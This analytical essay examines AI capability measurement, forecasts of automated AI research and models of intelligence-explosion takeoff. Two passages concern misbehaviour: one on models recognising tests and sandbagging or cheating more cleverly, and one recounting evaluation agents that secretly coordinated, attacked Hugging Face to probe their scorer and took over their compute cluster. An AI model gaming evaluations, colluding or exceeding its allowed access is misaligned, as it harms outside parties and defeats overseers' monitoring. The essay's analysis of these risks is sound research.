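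Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested six models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capability. A model that fails this standard could still be dangerous, for example if it is very good at hacking.

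### Hacking, and getting the most out of a model

Of the abilities in which AI systems have shown striking results, hacking is the closest to takeover. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* says the rating means that the model can find unknown vulnerabilities and build working attacks on well-defended systems largely by itself. OpenAI says that in testing, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The company has restricted access to the most dangerous abilities to a small group of vetted users.

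OpenAI made these claims about its own product, but a company has little to gain from a rating that forces it to restrict what it sells. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build such attacks, so the test can no longer distinguish Astra from a much better system. Breaking into a system is only one part of taking over, which would also require keeping control once the owners noticed.

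Other tests understate what a model can do because the testers haven't found the best way to use it. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and it can make a large difference to scores. In the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, an AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which discards its reasoning after each move, and 99.9% on one that let it keep that reasoning. The lower score is better for comparing companies' models, since all of them face the same conditions. But the higher score is more relevant to judging danger, because anyone using Astra for a long project would let it keep its reasoning.

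METR's results vary with the setup too, though usually by less. When METR moved the same tasks to new testing software, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. The drop for GPT-4o doesn't look like chance, because the model scored significantly higher across the tasks with the old software, which seems to have elicited slightly better performance. Testers also have limited time. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before release, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks, while users have months after release to discover what the testers missed.

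A model may also recognize that it is being tested, and could then fail on purpose to hide an ability or behave well only because it expects someone to check. This recognition is part of situational awareness, one of the dangerous capabilities that TakeOverBench tracks, and better models will presumably have more of it. This affects tests of good behavior most because, as Christiano warns, penalizing cheating sometimes produces a model that cheats more cleverly. A passing result could then mean that the model is honest or that it knows what the testers look for.

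### What the Hugging Face attack adds

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is valuable evidence because nobody had designed it to test whether AI agents would attack a real company. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. A later METR investigation found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

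The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. A capability score can't measure that kind of failure, which depends as much on the people monitoring the AI as on the AI itself.

METR thought the agents wanted to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked more than they wanted to steal the answers. They evidently knew that something was scoring them but misbehaved anyway. This motive is somewhat reassuring, because agents that care about a score may have no interest in seizing power, but it is also alarming that an ordinary wish to do well on a test was enough to make hundreds of agents attack an outside company.

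In Christiano's account, the agents also ended up taking over the computing cluster that was running their evaluation. They had no ambition to take full control and did not see humans as obstacles. Agents that care only about a score could still come to see the humans who can lower it as obstacles. The incident makes that step easier to imagine, but it does not show that current agents would take it.

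The attack is even weaker evidence about whether AI agents would succeed. The agents got into one company's systems, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it understood what had happened. Cotra's "unrecoverable loss of control" would require agents to hold on to what they had taken while a government searched for them, and these agents never had to do that. The attack is stronger evidence that AI agents will coordinate without permission and break rules than that they could keep power against people determined to take it back.

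## Turning measurements into a date for automated AI research

The quickest way to get a date out of METR's time horizons is to assume that they'll keep doubling at a steady rate. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Suppose an AI could do all of a leading company's coding once its horizon reached a year of skilled work, or about 2,000 hours. The number of doublings still to come would be

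log₂(2,000 ÷ 12) ≈ 7.4

In January 2026 METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days over its whole series, which begins in 2019. At the faster rate, 7.4 doublings would take 1.8 years, ending in late 2027, and at the slower rate they would take 4.0 years, ending in early 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave an intermediate doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months.

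| Horizon required | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month (167 hours) | Early 2027 | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
| 1 working year (2,000 hours) | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
| 3 working years (6,000 hours) | Spring 2028 | Early 2029 | Late 2030 |
| 10 working years (20,000 hours) | Autumn 2028 | Autumn 2029 | Late 2031 |

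Raising the requirement from one year of work to ten adds only 3.3 doublings, which is less than a year at the fastest rate. Using the 196-day doubling time instead of the 89-day one adds more than two years to the forecast in the one-year row.

The starting point is also uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Starting from 5 hours instead of 12 moves the late-2027 date to spring 2028, and starting from 66 moves it to spring 2027. A company would also want coding that works more than half the time. According to Naam, METR's chart put Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about 4 hours in early 2026. Reaching 2,000 hours from there takes nine doublings, or three years at four months each, so requiring 80% reliability moves the mid-2028 date to early 2029.

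### Which horizon would be long enough?

Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, and the AI Futures Project doubts that any finite horizon is certain to be enough. The requirement is hard to estimate partly because the same AI has very different horizons on different kinds of work. In a Redwood Research post, Greenblatt estimated that the 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check was about 20 times longer than on METR's suite. He had previously expected it to be only about four times longer, but now thought that well over 100 times was plausible. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, he thought the horizon was two or three times shorter than on METR's suite.

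So a single model might have time horizons that differ by a factor of 40 to 60. That gap is five to six doublings, or about two years of progress if each doubling takes four months. A forecaster who thinks of coding as completing well-specified tickets will expect an automated coder much sooner than one who includes everything that engineers at an AI company do. The second view fits the definition better, because the AI has to replace the whole engineering staff.

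If real work is harder than METR's tasks by a constant factor, the date slips by a constant amount. At four months per doubling, Greenblatt's factor of two or three adds only four to six months, and Naam's gap of 33 times at OpenAI adds about 20. But Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's horizon on real tasks rose far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart did. If so, the doubling time for real work is longer than METR's, and the delay keeps growing. Greenblatt, writing in the spring, saw no sign that the gap was growing rapidly. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to establish whether it is growing, particularly when the company's staff may be giving harder work to better models.

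### Whether the trend bends

The table also assumes that horizons keep doubling at a constant rate. In its account of the original model, the AI Futures Project gave reasons why the doubling could slow down or speed up. It could slow down if companies run short of chips, electricity or investors' money, since computing power would then grow more slowly, and it could speed up if AI accelerates AI research.

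A separate argument for an upward bend is that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so the trend would have to steepen before such an AI could arrive. This could happen because a two-year project may need nearly the same skills as a one-year project, whereas going from one minute to two hours requires many new ones.

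Even a slight bend in the trend changes the forecast date a lot. Suppose the next doubling takes four months. If every later doubling also takes four months, the 7.4 doublings needed to reach a horizon of one working year take about 30 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they take 22 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each takes 10% more time, they take 41 months. METR's data are much too noisy to rule out a 10% change per doubling in either direction.

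Thomas Kwa of METR made this his main complaint about the AI Futures Model. The model has a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling gets, and he found that changing it could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubts that anyone can estimate the parameter precisely, because time horizon is too poorly defined. Although METR's own chart made the method popular, the AI Futures Project seems to have largely accepted his objection. In August 2026 it named disagreement over how much easier or harder doublings get as one of the "huge weaknesses" of relying on time horizons.

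### How much computing an automated coder needs

The AI Futures Model extrapolates progress against effective compute rather than calendar time. Effective compute is the computation used to train an AI, adjusted upward for better algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result with half the chips, effective compute doubles. The model then estimates how much effective compute an automated coder needs and when a company will have that much.

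Earlier forecasters based their estimates of the computation required on the human brain. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, estimated how many operations the brain performs per second and in 1988 predicted human-level AI in 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach and predicted the late 2020s. Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report instead estimated the computation needed to train something like a brain, allowed for improving algorithms, and gave a median of 2050. Davidson's takeoff model kept the brain-based requirement but assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research, which gave 2040.

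The AI Futures Project calls this method's record surprisingly good. That seems generous to Moravec, whose two dates are 30 years apart, but Kurzweil and Legg do look better than most people who were guessing in 2000. Such forecasts can go wrong even if the brain is the right comparison. Computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected, and with newer data his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

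Once AI could do useful work, forecasters could estimate the requirement from the AI's own performance. The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model does this with time horizons. It starts from a guess at the horizon an automated coder needs and works out how much effective compute would produce it. It then simulates the growth of chips, staff, algorithms and automated coding many times with different settings, and records when each simulated company reaches that level of effective compute.

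In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he cut the required task length from three years to one. With a constant doubling time of four months, that cut brings the date forward by about six months.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

In the August update, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead added two more ways to set the requirement. They now give the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

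Their main reason for extrapolating uplift instead of horizons is that they have a better idea of how much uplift an automated coder would provide than of what horizon it would have. They also think uplift's path is closer to a plain exponential, so the argument about whether the trend bends matters less. The drawback is that the extrapolation's starting point is less certain, because uplift is harder to measure. METR can run a new model on its tasks and publish a horizon, but nobody can easily observe how long the same engineers would have taken without AI.

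An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the authors subtract 1 and assume that the remainder grows exponentially. If U₀ is the present uplift, U₁ is the uplift an automated coder would give, and D is the doubling time in months, then

months to wait = D × log₂[(U₁ − 1) ÷ (U₀ − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2x for the present uplift, 20x for an automated coder and 5 months for the doubling time. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings. At 5 months each, these take about 21 months, from August 2026 to spring 2028.

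The requirement is as high as 20x because coding is made up of many tasks that all have to get done. By the time AI can barely do the hardest of them alone, it will be extremely fast at the rest, and engineers who have it can spend all their time on the few tasks where they still help. If the work of humans and AI simply added together, the uplift would be only 2x, since a company at the milestone would be indifferent between its human coders and its AI.

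The next table changes one of Kokotajlo's inputs at a time.

| Input changed | Doublings needed | Wait from August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 months | Spring 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 months | Late 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4x | 2.7 | 13 months | Autumn 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 months | Spring 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
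| Automated coder gives 32x | 5.0 | 25 months | Autumn 2028 |

The 32x in the last row is the full model's median, and using it adds less than four months. The present uplift affects the date far more, especially when it's low. Assuming that AI now makes engineers 20% faster rather than 4% faster moves the date by nearly a year.

### Where the uplift numbers come from

The low values in the table come from a METR productivity study, which found that AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. The 4x comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff and is the geometric mean of their estimates of how much AI sped them up. Greenblatt's private estimate was 1.7x for all the labor in AI research, and the figure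 for coding alone should be higher. Kokotajlo's 2x is his judgment based on all of this evidence, not a number measured by any study.

The doubling time is even less certain. In an earlier Anthropic survey, which covered the model Sonnet 4.5, the median answer was 1.25x. Going from 1.25x to 4x raises uplift minus 1 from 0.25 to 3, a twelvefold increase in about seven months, or a doubling roughly every two months. The forecasters thought this was too fast, because the April survey covered Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend. They recalculated as if a model that good had arrived on trend, about a year after the earlier survey, and got 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then lengthened this to 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who both thought progress was slower.

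The two surveys aren't directly comparable either. The earlier figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the later one is a geometric mean. Heavy users probably gain more than their colleagues, so the earlier figure for typical staff may have been below 1.25x, which would mean even faster growth.

Staff at an AI company probably overrate their own product, but a constant exaggeration needn't distort the doubling time. If employees always report three times the true gain, a reported uplift of 4x (a gain of 3) means a real uplift of 2x (a gain of 1), and the real gain doubles as fast as the reported one. The doubling time is wrong only if the exaggeration changes, which could easily happen when a company gives its staff an exciting new model and asks them soon afterwards how much faster they are.

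### Revenue, and three methods that agree

The other new anchor is the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. The forecasters find that this revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They then guess how much annual revenue a company would have when it first had an automated coder.

Revenue is a loose proxy for coding ability. A company can earn more by using more of its chips to serve customers or by raising its profit margins, without its AI getting any better. To allow for this, the forecast assumes that revenue now grows five- to sevenfold a year, though Anthropic's had grown tenfold a year for several years. Because growth is so fast, a large error in the revenue level at which an automated coder is expected has a limited effect on the date. If the true level is ten times the estimate, the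 date slips by only 14 to 17 months.

Estimates based on time horizon, uplift and revenue gave very similar dates for the automated coder, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. Kokotajlo said he had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would produce, and became slightly more confident when the results matched. He counted his tracking of the AI 2027 scenario as another method that supported the same conclusion.

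The agreement is some evidence for the dates, since the revenue method could have given 2035, which would have been a reason to doubt the others. But it is far from independent confirmation, because the same people chose the inputs for all of the methods after years of forecasting the same event. They concede that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift inputs.

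The methods also all rely on the same assumptions about how effective compute will grow, so a mistake about chips or algorithms would shift all the dates in the same direction. The 20x requirement also comes from the full model, rounded down from 32x. And the data all describe the same few companies during the same boom. When Anthropic releases an unusually good model, the model's horizon, the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff and the company's revenue all go up.

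Lifland and Halstead both made their personal forecasts less confident than the model's. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and for shortages of training data. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought both figures were too high and lowered them to 60% and 80%.

They call these adjusted forecasts "all-things-considered", but the forecasts still assume the fastest path, without deliberate slowdowns. Before August they had been unclear about whether they allowed for such slowdowns, so their older medians may not be comparable with the newer ones.

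### METR's eight-parameter model

Kwa's own model is the closest thing to an outside check. He published it in February 2026 after about 15 hours of work, with 8 parameters to the AI Futures Model's 33 and no use of time horizons at all. At the center are two equations:

growth rate of S = [L ÷ (1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

f = 1 ÷ (1 + [E ÷ (C × S)]^v)

S is the software's efficiency, C is the company's computing power, L is its human research staff, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. As f rises, the humans concentrate on the remaining tasks, which multiplies their effective labor by 1/(1 − f). They get twice as much done when half the tasks are automated, and a hundred times as much when 99% are. The exponent α controls how much extra labor helps, ζ controls how much extra computing power helps, and β controls how much harder each improvement is to find than the last.

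The second equation uses effective compute, C × S, to calculate the share of tasks that AI does. AI does half the tasks when effective compute equals E, and v sets how quickly the share rises after that. On Kwa's estimates, getting from 50% to 73% takes about 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. The range is wide because nobody has measured this well.

Kwa made several assumptions that push the date later: that AI never automates quite 100% of the work, that no task can substitute for another, and that capability growth doesn't speed up by itself. The median simulation still reaches 99% automation in 2032. By 2035 most simulated companies produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research as they do today.

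That looks about four years later than Kokotajlo's spring 2028, but the two models are more alike than the dates suggest. In Kwa's model, uplift is 1/(1 − f), so uplift minus 1 equals (C × S ÷ E)^v. It therefore grows exponentially whenever effective compute does, as Kokotajlo assumes. Kwa starts with software efficiency growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, or 13-fold together. With his range for v, uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 to 14 months, with a middle value of about 9. Kokotajlo's doubling time of 5 months is at the fast end of that range.

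Much of the remaining difference comes from using different thresholds. An automation share of 99% means an uplift of 100x, whereas Kokotajlo's 20x corresponds to 95%. With the middle values of Kwa's ranges and constant growth rates, uplift would reach 20x in late 2029 and 100x nearly two years later. Using 99% instead of 95% therefore accounts for a little under half of the apparent four-year disagreement. Some of the rest arises because Kwa's model covers all research tasks, while Kokotajlo's calculation covers only coding, which companies will probably automate first.

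Kwa found that the date depended mostly on β and v, and that 99% automation came after 2036 only when both were set to pessimistic values. He concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. That conclusion is too strong for his evidence. His ranges were educated guesses drawn from other timeline models and from asking around, so if those forecasters share a mistaken view of v, his range for it could miss the true value. He also couldn't test the model against past data, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

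### The November revision

The August forecasts were out of date in less than three months. On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on Anthropic, where four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks. They estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not surprise them, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

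Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translated this into a 1.7x speedup due to AI in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4%.

They now forecast the superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone than the automated coder and their strict version of fully automated AI research. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was around 2030. In November they all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slowed development. Their methods gave a range of dates.

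| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend staff's self-reported labor uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth of uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

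The latest date comes from extending uplift, the kind of extrapolation the forecasters had trusted most in August. The earliest comes from filtering the full model to remove runs that don't match reality. It deserves the least trust because, with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than one run in 25 survives, so the date depends on the model's extreme runs. Filtering is a sensible way to update a model that is basically right, but if so few runs match because something in the model is wrong, the surviving runs have the same fault. Lifland and colleagues looked for such a fault and reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the speedup in May to have been only 1.2x, the filtered date moved later.

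The revision also shows what went wrong with the August inputs. The August forecast treated Mythos Preview as a lucky jump above the trend and lengthened the doubling time to correct for it. Kokotajlo lengthened it again out of deference to Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If METR is right, the jump was part of a real acceleration and both corrections went in the wrong direction, an error that the agreement between three methods in August did not reveal.

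METR may be wrong. Outsiders can't check the most important evidence in the report because Anthropic redacted it, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offered another explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of short posts begun that year. Anthropic may have got the same one-off benefit from training models to reason at length that OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started this training. Anthropic's rate of improvement showed no such change until late 2025, when it rose by a similar factor.

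If that explanation is right, forecasters shouldn't expect the trend to keep bending upward, which weakens the filtered model more than the straight-line extrapolation of research taste. The extrapolation assumes no further acceleration and still gives a date in 2027, provided that Anthropic keeps up its recent pace and that the estimate of its current models' research taste is correct. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and said he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

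## Modelling how fast capability grows after that

Once AI does the research that improves AI, better software gives a company more and better automated researchers, but each further improvement takes more research to find. The intelligence explosion that I. J. Good predicted follows only if the first effect is stronger than the second, and most takeoff models are built to estimate whether it is.

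### The basic equation

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones used in 1995 for technological progress in general. Let A be the efficiency of the software, so that doubling A means getting the same work out of half the computing power, and let R be the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant k sets the overall speed. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research helps. Economists usually put it at 1 or below, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and research effort stays the same, the growth rate halves each time A doubles.

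While humans do the research, R grows only as fast as the company can hire. Once AI does it on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. R is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as the software improves. If λ is smaller, growth slows down, and if the two are equal, A keeps doubling at a steady rate. Researchers usually express this through the returns to research, r = λ/β, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When r is above 1, each doubling of research effort improves the software enough that the next doubling takes less time.

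Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling after full automation takes three months. If λ is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before, so the first five take 3.0, 2.6, 2.3, 2.0 and 1.7 months. The table gives the total time in months.

| Doublings of software efficiency | λ = 1.2 (r = 1.2) | λ = 1.0 (r = 1.0) | λ = 0.8 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (32 times as efficient) | 11.6 | 15 | 20 |
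| 10 (about 1,000 times) | 17 | 30 | 61 |
| 15 (about 33,000 times) | 20 | 45 | 141 |
| Infinitely many | 23 | Never | Never |

Five doublings take less than nine months longer with r = 0.8 than with r = 1.2, but fifteen take ten years longer. So r matters a great deal only if superintelligence is many doublings beyond the first fully automated research.

Nobody knows how many doublings away it is, partly because A measures efficiency rather than intelligence. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that equations like this one describe a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI workers rises rapidly. He regards that as something of a lower bound, because the automated researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

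The 23 months in the bottom row are the sum of an infinite series of shrinking doubling times, and should not be taken literally. One day before the 23 months were up, the software would be about 170 trillion times as efficient as at the start and doubling every three hours. Long before then, something the equation leaves out would limit growth, such as the time needed to run experiments or a physical limit on software efficiency. The curve could still fit the first ten doublings well, and those might be enough to transform the world.

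r alone doesn't determine the speed. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling speeds up growth by only 7% instead of 15%, and the limit rises from 23 months to 45.

It also leaves out the jump in speed when automation arrives. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, while such companies employ thousands. If research effort rose a thousandfold overnight, progress would be about 8 times as fast with a λ of 0.3 and 63 times as fast with a λ of 0.6. With r below 1, this burst would fade, but it might last long enough to produce a dangerous system.

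### What anyone knows about r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over the same period. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses logarithmic growth rates of 0.92 a year for efficiency and 0.86 a year for the staff of AI companies, which gives an r of 1.07.

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, also collected earlier estimates. Tom Davidson produced two of them at the research nonprofit Forethought, one with Daniel Eth and one with Tom Houlden. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, looked at language models and computer vision (software that recognizes images).

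| Estimate | Kind of software | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several kinds | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
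| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are a little above 1, but four of the six ranges extend well below it. The ranges also understate how poor the underlying data are.

Researchers disagree about how fast software efficiency has been growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists published estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year when every kind of software improvement is counted. If research effort triples each year, the lowest estimate makes r about 0.4 and the highest makes it about 2.1. The choice of estimate therefore determines whether r is below 1, which implies slowing progress, or above 1, which implies accelerating progress.

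Research effort is hard to measure too. Staff numbers include people who do no research, and they leave out the chips that researchers used for experiments. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing faster than the companies' staff, so counting it as part of research effort would make effort grow faster and lower the estimate of r.

The history may also be the wrong guide, because all of it comes from years in which humans did the research and training runs kept getting bigger. According to work by Hans Gundlach and others that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, better algorithms have helped large training runs much more than small ones. If new algorithms help only when the next run is bigger, software progress could stall once the amount of hardware stops growing. But companies may have found algorithms of that kind because they were scaling up, and might look for different ones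 if chips were scarce. This seems possible to me, but no leading company has had to try it.

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, work out what Ho and Whitfill's central values of 1.2 to 1.9 would imply. If r stayed in that range after full automation and there were no other bottlenecks, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. But r may well fall as the easy gains run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already gets 50% of the possible performance out of a chip, so researchers can double its efficiency only once.

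### How long one trip round the loop takes

The real improvement loop moves in steps, although the basic equation treats it as continuous. An AI has to find an improvement, the company has to build it into a new system, and the new system has to start work. Ord calls the time these steps take the "generation time" and proves that it determines whether growth can become infinite by a fixed date.

Suppose the generation time never falls below some minimum, such as one week. The loop can then go round only a finite number of times before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite on that date, however fast the gains grow. Infinite growth by a fixed date therefore requires infinitely many trips before it, so the generation time has to approach zero.

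For capability to grow without limit in a finite time, the time each generation takes has to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so infinitely many generations never fit into a finite period. If the times do have a finite sum, the size of the gains hardly matters, because even a fixed gain per generation is enough.

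Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring the generation time close to zero. This is the best reason to disregard the 23-month limit, but takeoff could still be fast. In the example with r = 1.2, suppose that each generation gives one doubling and takes at least a month. The minimum starts to matter at the ninth doubling, but by month 23 the software's efficiency has still doubled 15 times, to about 33,000 times its starting level.

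Ord's own guess is that growth will accelerate while automation shortens the loop, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off. He adds that AI research at ten times human speed could be dangerous even if the growth curve kept its ordinary shape.

Training is the slowest step that forecasters know about. Chan and colleagues say a large training run can take three months or more. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model did not include the time needed to retrain a model with new algorithms. It now simulates the leading company's training runs, which makes its takeoffs somewhat slower and very fast ones less likely.

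A company could shorten its training runs, since software that is twice as efficient can train the same model in half the time. But a doubling used to save time would not also produce a better model. The company could also keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, though nobody knows how much better a model can get that way.

The AI Futures Model omitted retraining for so long that Halstead suspects it still omits other slow steps. He therefore gives a 25% chance to a minimum of six months between the automated coder and TED-AI (AI that matches top human experts at virtually everything).

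*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) gets a similar speed limit from a model like those used for epidemics. The model's reproduction number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. If the number is 1.5 and a development cycle takes six months, the effect of a small improvement can grow by at most 50% every six months. Adding chips or researchers can bring growth closer to that limit but can't raise it. In the model, research eventually gets hard enough to push the number below 1, and the self-amplifying period ends.

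### Experiments, data and the work left to humans

Automated researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to think. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If the number of researchers doubles but the number of experiments doesn't, research effort may rise very little.

How much a fixed supply of experiments limits research depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more thinking can replace experiments. Suppose that thinking and experiments initially matter equally, and that thinking then becomes unlimited while experiments stay fixed. Research effort can at most double if the elasticity is 0.5, triple if it is 0.61, and rise about thirtyfold if it is 0.83. At 1 or above, there is no limit. But even at 1, doubling the number of researchers with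 experiments still fixed raises research effort by only 41%. That halves λ, so an r of 1.2 becomes 0.6 and the loop slows down.

Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative cost of researchers and computing. Their results range from almost no substitution to easy substitution, depending on how they treat the size of experiments. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion.

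People who expect a bottleneck argue that small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models. Their opponents reply that researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small training runs, and that better researchers would waste fewer experiments. More efficient software also reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given quality. The same chips can run more tests every time A doubles if a useful test means training a model as good as last year's, but not if it means using a hundredth of the company's chips for a week. Companies run both kinds of test, and because estimates of r are so close to 1, even a moderate need for the second kind could prevent acceleration.

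There is some evidence that spending more on automated researchers stops helping quite soon. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that hobbyists compete to train quickly. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little progress after the first few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated $2,500 of labor for each 1% of extra speed. The result for the agents comes from a single run on a small model, and a newer AI might get much further.

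The work that AI can't do is another possible bottleneck. The basic equation assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore argues that an explosion on fixed hardware can happen only if AI comes to need less compute to run and the share of research tasks that only humans can do shrinks fast enough. Doing well on one of these conditions can't make up for failing on the other.

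His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion to occur. They do in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from the growth rate of efficiency. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

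The capability figure is probably too favorable. Tadepalli derives it from METR's time horizons by assuming that an AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. Real models fail at some short tasks, particularly where software can't check the answer. If choosing a research direction stays hard for AI, the human share will shrink more slowly than Tadepalli's assumption implies. His model also omits the computing power needed for experiments, so the 49% doesn't reflect that bottleneck.

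Data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Models increasingly learn from their own attempts instead, which works well in AI research because an agent can make a change and quickly see whether it helped. In biology, feedback may come from slow and expensive experiments.

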